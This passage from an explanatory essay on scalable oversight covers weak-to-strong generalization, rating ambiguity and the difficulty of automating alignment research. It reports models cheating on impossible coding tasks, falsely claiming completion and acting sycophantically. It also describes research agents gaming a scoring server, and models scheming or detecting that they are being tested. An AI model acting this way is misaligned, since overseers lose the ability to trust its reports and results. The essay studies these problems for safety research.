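To choose between the explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasonable behaviour. The choice formula includes the assumption that mistakes are random, so it counts any consistent liking for polish as part of what the person values. A developer who instead assumes that only the qualities named in the instructions matter will call the same liking a bias. A developer could also assume that people judge better with more time and evidence, so that when a quick rating and a careful one differ, the careful one is closer to the truth.

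Ratings can't prove any of these assumptions. But people often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some of these assumptions.

Their poker example shows how the same decision can fit opposite aims, depending on what the person believes. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

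Someone who could read Alice's reasoning and knew what each step referred to might be able to tell which aim she has. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, much as it helps to give raters the sources, but the observer would still have to assume that she then pursues her aim competently.

(Lang and colleagues' ambiguity is a separate problem, which can remain even when developers know exactly what a rater believes.)

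Developers can avoid much of the problem by deciding for themselves what makes an output good. If they decide that a summary's worth is its faithfulness, they no longer have to infer this from the ratings. They still need indirect evidence to tell which summaries are faithful.

### Extrapolating from easier tasks

Developers can measure raters' discrimination on tasks with known answers and extend the trend to harder ones. Suppose that each unfaithful summary misreports one of its sources, and that raters check three sources at random and approve the summary unless they find a mistake. Their discrimination is 3 divided by the number of sources, or 0.60 for five sources, 0.30 for ten and 0.15 for twenty. For summaries with eighty sources, which nobody has time to check fully, a developer would predict about 0.04.

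The prediction depends on the raters and the system behaving as they did on the shorter summaries. If the mistakes in longer summaries occur mainly in obscure sources that raters never open, discrimination is zero. It could be negative if raters judge by polish instead and the unfaithful summaries are more polished. The measurements on five to twenty sources are consistent with all these outcomes.

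*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the same difficulty in training AI systems. A developer might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. This may not work if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, and nobody can measure how well the skill transfers unless they can judge the experiments. The paper treats a drop in performance between training and actual use as a smaller concern, because developers can continue training on data from actual use.

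The quality of AI models' writing is weak evidence of how well they will do tasks where human feedback is wrong. Some people expect training on many tasks with checkable answers to improve models at everything else too, and they can cite how well models already write. But the paper argues that people judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it from direct feedback.

The paper suggests testing a method of extrapolation on tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot, or on research problems that were solved after a model's training data ends. Both tests rely on a known answer, so a method that passes has been shown to work only on problems whose answers could eventually be checked.

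### Strong students of weak teachers

A capable system may also correct some of its supervisor's mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a weak language model in place of the human supervisor. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a model at about the level of GPT-4, trained only on the answers of a model at about the level of GPT-2, closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

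Researchers measure this by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Some explanations of why students outperform their teachers would also apply to human supervisors, and others might not. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, think that a strong model may already have learned the right concept in earlier training. This concept can fit the teacher's labels more simply than a rule that also reproduces the teacher's scattered mistakes. Other researchers attribute the gain to stopping training before the student learns the mistakes, or to training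 methods that discourage a close fit to the labels. One theory described in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) holds only if the student cannot fit the mistakes at all.

On any of these accounts, a student is likely to copy a mistake that follows a simple rule. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from Burns and colleagues that strong models could imitate errors that are easy to learn. Many human errors are easy to learn, such as preferring answers that agree with the user. Human writing also contains a huge number of examples of what people believe and get wrong, but few or none of GPT-2's mistakes. A model trained on that writing may therefore reproduce human errors much more easily, in which case results from experiments with weak models are too optimistic.

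The experiments also cover only some of the problems with human ratings. In the usual set-up, the teacher and student read the same text but differ in skill. A human rater who hasn't opened the sources lacks evidence available to the system, and may also like being flattered.

A developer can at least measure how often the student disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a bound that uses this disagreement, called the misfit:

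student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. If ε is also 0.12, the bound guarantees no improvement. The misfit can be calculated without correct answers, but it doesn't determine ε, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the student has improved. The paper suggests averaging several teachers to make ε smaller, but as with human raters, averaging doesn't remove errors they share.

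Other work tries to identify which labels to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This should help if the student tends to be more confident when it is right, but not if it has confidently learned the bias. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students of weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and confidently wrong labels can derail learning when conditions change.

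AI agents have since nearly closed the gap in one setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels. Developers who don't know the right answers can't run such a search, so they would have to find a method on a task with known answers and hope that it carries over to their own task.

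The team's transfer tests had mixed results. The best method also worked on mathematics and on programming problems, where the test problems were harder than the training ones. Another good method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, but haven't shown this.

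### Ruling out wrong answers

Experts who don't know the right answer can sometimes recognise a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, each within one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer in that person's field is correct. If the specialist says no, that answer is ruled out. A system that chose the right answer never chose the ruled-out one. A system that chose a wrong answer has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having chosen it, because every wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out. If q is the share of these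 questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out answer, then:

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and q = 0.90, accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 70%. A ruled-out answer is weaker evidence than a known answer. At 70% accuracy, matching the precision of 100 known answers takes about 386 ruled-out answers when there are four options, and about 1,243 when there are ten.

Choosing the specialist at random prevents one source of bias, since specialists can't rule out only the obviously wrong answers. But the method assumes their verdicts are right. Suppose the system is 70% accurate on questions with four options, and specialists asked about one of its wrong answers find it convincing half the time. The questions on which they are convinced drop out of the set of rejections, so the formula gives an accuracy of 84%. If the system's wrong answers always convinced them, the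 formula would give 100%.

Dividing a question among specialists helps when the raters' main problem is a lack of expertise, but it doesn't reveal misconceptions that the specialists and the system share. It also requires a list of possible answers that includes the right one, and a research summary doesn't come with such a list.

A second AI model can also help identify likely mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one model's answers were under another model. On a broad test of knowledge, a wrong answer was less probable under the second model than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time. This method doesn't require correct answers, although the researchers needed them to test it. It also misses any mistake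 that both models share.

### When several ratings are defensible

Disagreement is weaker evidence of a mistake if the instructions allow more than one reasonable rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters in that situation have to choose only one.

Suppose half the raters call a comment toxic and half do not. They may hold firm opposing views, or they may all find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. The votes are the same in both cases. But if a website removes any comment that at least three-quarters of people find it reasonable to call toxic, it should keep the comment in the first case, where only half do, and remove it in the second, where everyone does.

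Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, asking people to choose one rating doesn't reveal which ratings they consider reasonable unless the task specifies what to choose when several fit. One solution is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. Another is to ask raters to mark every rating they find reasonable.

One study tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. By the usual measure, agreement with the single answers people chose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Yet Claude's decisions to keep or remove comments matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's did.

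The size of that difference depends on how often someone who picked one rating would also have accepted another. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this rate, because the datasets contain only people's single choices. They tried a range of rates taken from the AI judges, for which they could collect both single choices and all acceptable ratings. In these simulations, having both kinds of human answer for 100 items worked nearly as well as having them for all items. Collecting both from real raters would show how much of the disagreement comes from unclear instructions, but not whether a rating everyone finds reasonable is right.

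### Training for a better rater than the one available

Developers often know that one rating is more trustworthy than another without knowing whether either is right. Harris and colleagues use this knowledge by telling the model, in each training example, how good the evaluator is. After training, they tell the model that its evaluator is better than any in the training data and hope that it behaves to suit that evaluator.

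In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which was labeled in the prompt. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a value the model had never seen.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
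| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Of the nine training runs with correct labels, six learned to follow the label and three remained sycophantic, a difference the average does not show.

The rewards also made this test easier than it sounds. If suggestibility is spread evenly over its range, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so honesty earns a model without labels nothing extra. But in half of the examples, the evaluator was only mildly suggestible and honesty earned more. A model that could read the labels had already learned to be honest with the less suggestible evaluators and only had to continue. If raters can't detect a mistake at all, there are no examples in which honesty earns more.

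In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on articles labelled as having a progressive or conservative slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The labels prevented some of the harm from the biased data but not all of it, since the original model had scored 82.0% before any training on slanted articles.

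The shuffled labels show that the method requires accurate descriptions of the feedback. Evaluation limits may be easier to describe accurately than biases. A developer can record that a rater had six minutes and opened two sources, but may not know that the rater is swayed by a confident tone. If the developer asks for a summary that would satisfy somebody who had read every source, only somebody who has read them all can confirm that the request worked.

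### Alignment research as the hard case

These methods all depend on some judgement that people can make reliably. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research may not offer enough such judgements. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to make the next one safe. At each stage, the agents and human researchers estimate the probability that the next system is "scheming", meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. The argument doesn't require any of the research agents to be scheming.

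Its first premise is that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper calls these tasks "fuzzy", as opposed to "crisp", a distinction it takes from Jan Leike. Its evidence that expert judgement can go badly wrong comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a "luminiferous aether" carried light, until experiments and a new theory made them abandon the idea. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty when they decide what a model's behaviour in a test implies about its behaviour when it could do serious harm.

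The second premise is that agents trained on flawed judgements will make systematic errors. For this, the paper relies on reports about current models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, but they include only cases that somebody caught. The claim that other errors will escape notice depends on the earlier argument that training for approval favours the mistakes reviewers miss.

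The paper gives a hypothetical example of a mistake unlike those humans make, in which an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. The paper suggests that models could also pick up much subtler clues, citing a study in which language models recognised their own writing. Agents will also produce far more research than people do, which will leave reviewers less time for each result.

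Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion if somebody combines them badly. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each of ten papers reports a result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 10% × 50%, or 1 in 20. Reviewers who found no mistakes in any of the papers could still underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 3,000 if they treated the papers as independent.

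Physics recovered from the aether because later experiments exposed the error. But in its last step, the paper argues that a wrong safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous AI system before anyone discovers the mistake. It considers methods that split a hard judgement into easier ones, such as a debate between two AI systems, but finds that some of the smaller questions would still be hard to judge. Existing versions of these methods also have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

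### How much alignment research people can check

The best reply is that people can check much of this research more easily than the argument implies. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that a lot of empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Agents run experiments that others can repeat. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also showed that agents can make rapid progress on an alignment problem when success has a numerical score. They expect a general solution to weak-to-strong training to help with problems without one.

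Their experiment also shows that people can catch agents gaming the score. On mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without learning from the weak teacher. On programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. The team noticed and stopped using these two tasks to guide the search.

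This reply is convincing for individual experiments with measurable results, but much less so for the final judgement about whether a new system is safe. Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents that improved models' scores on public tests for problems such as deception and sycophancy, but calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Someone still has to judge how much a better score on a deception test lowers the chance that a more capable system will deceive people when it matters.

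Researchers could measure part of this risk. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team tries to find them with the help of AI agents. This would show which planted errors reviewers miss. The paper also suggests testing whether agents can combine related evidence by having them predict correlated events, since the outcomes eventually become known. Neither test would show how often reviewers miss a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.
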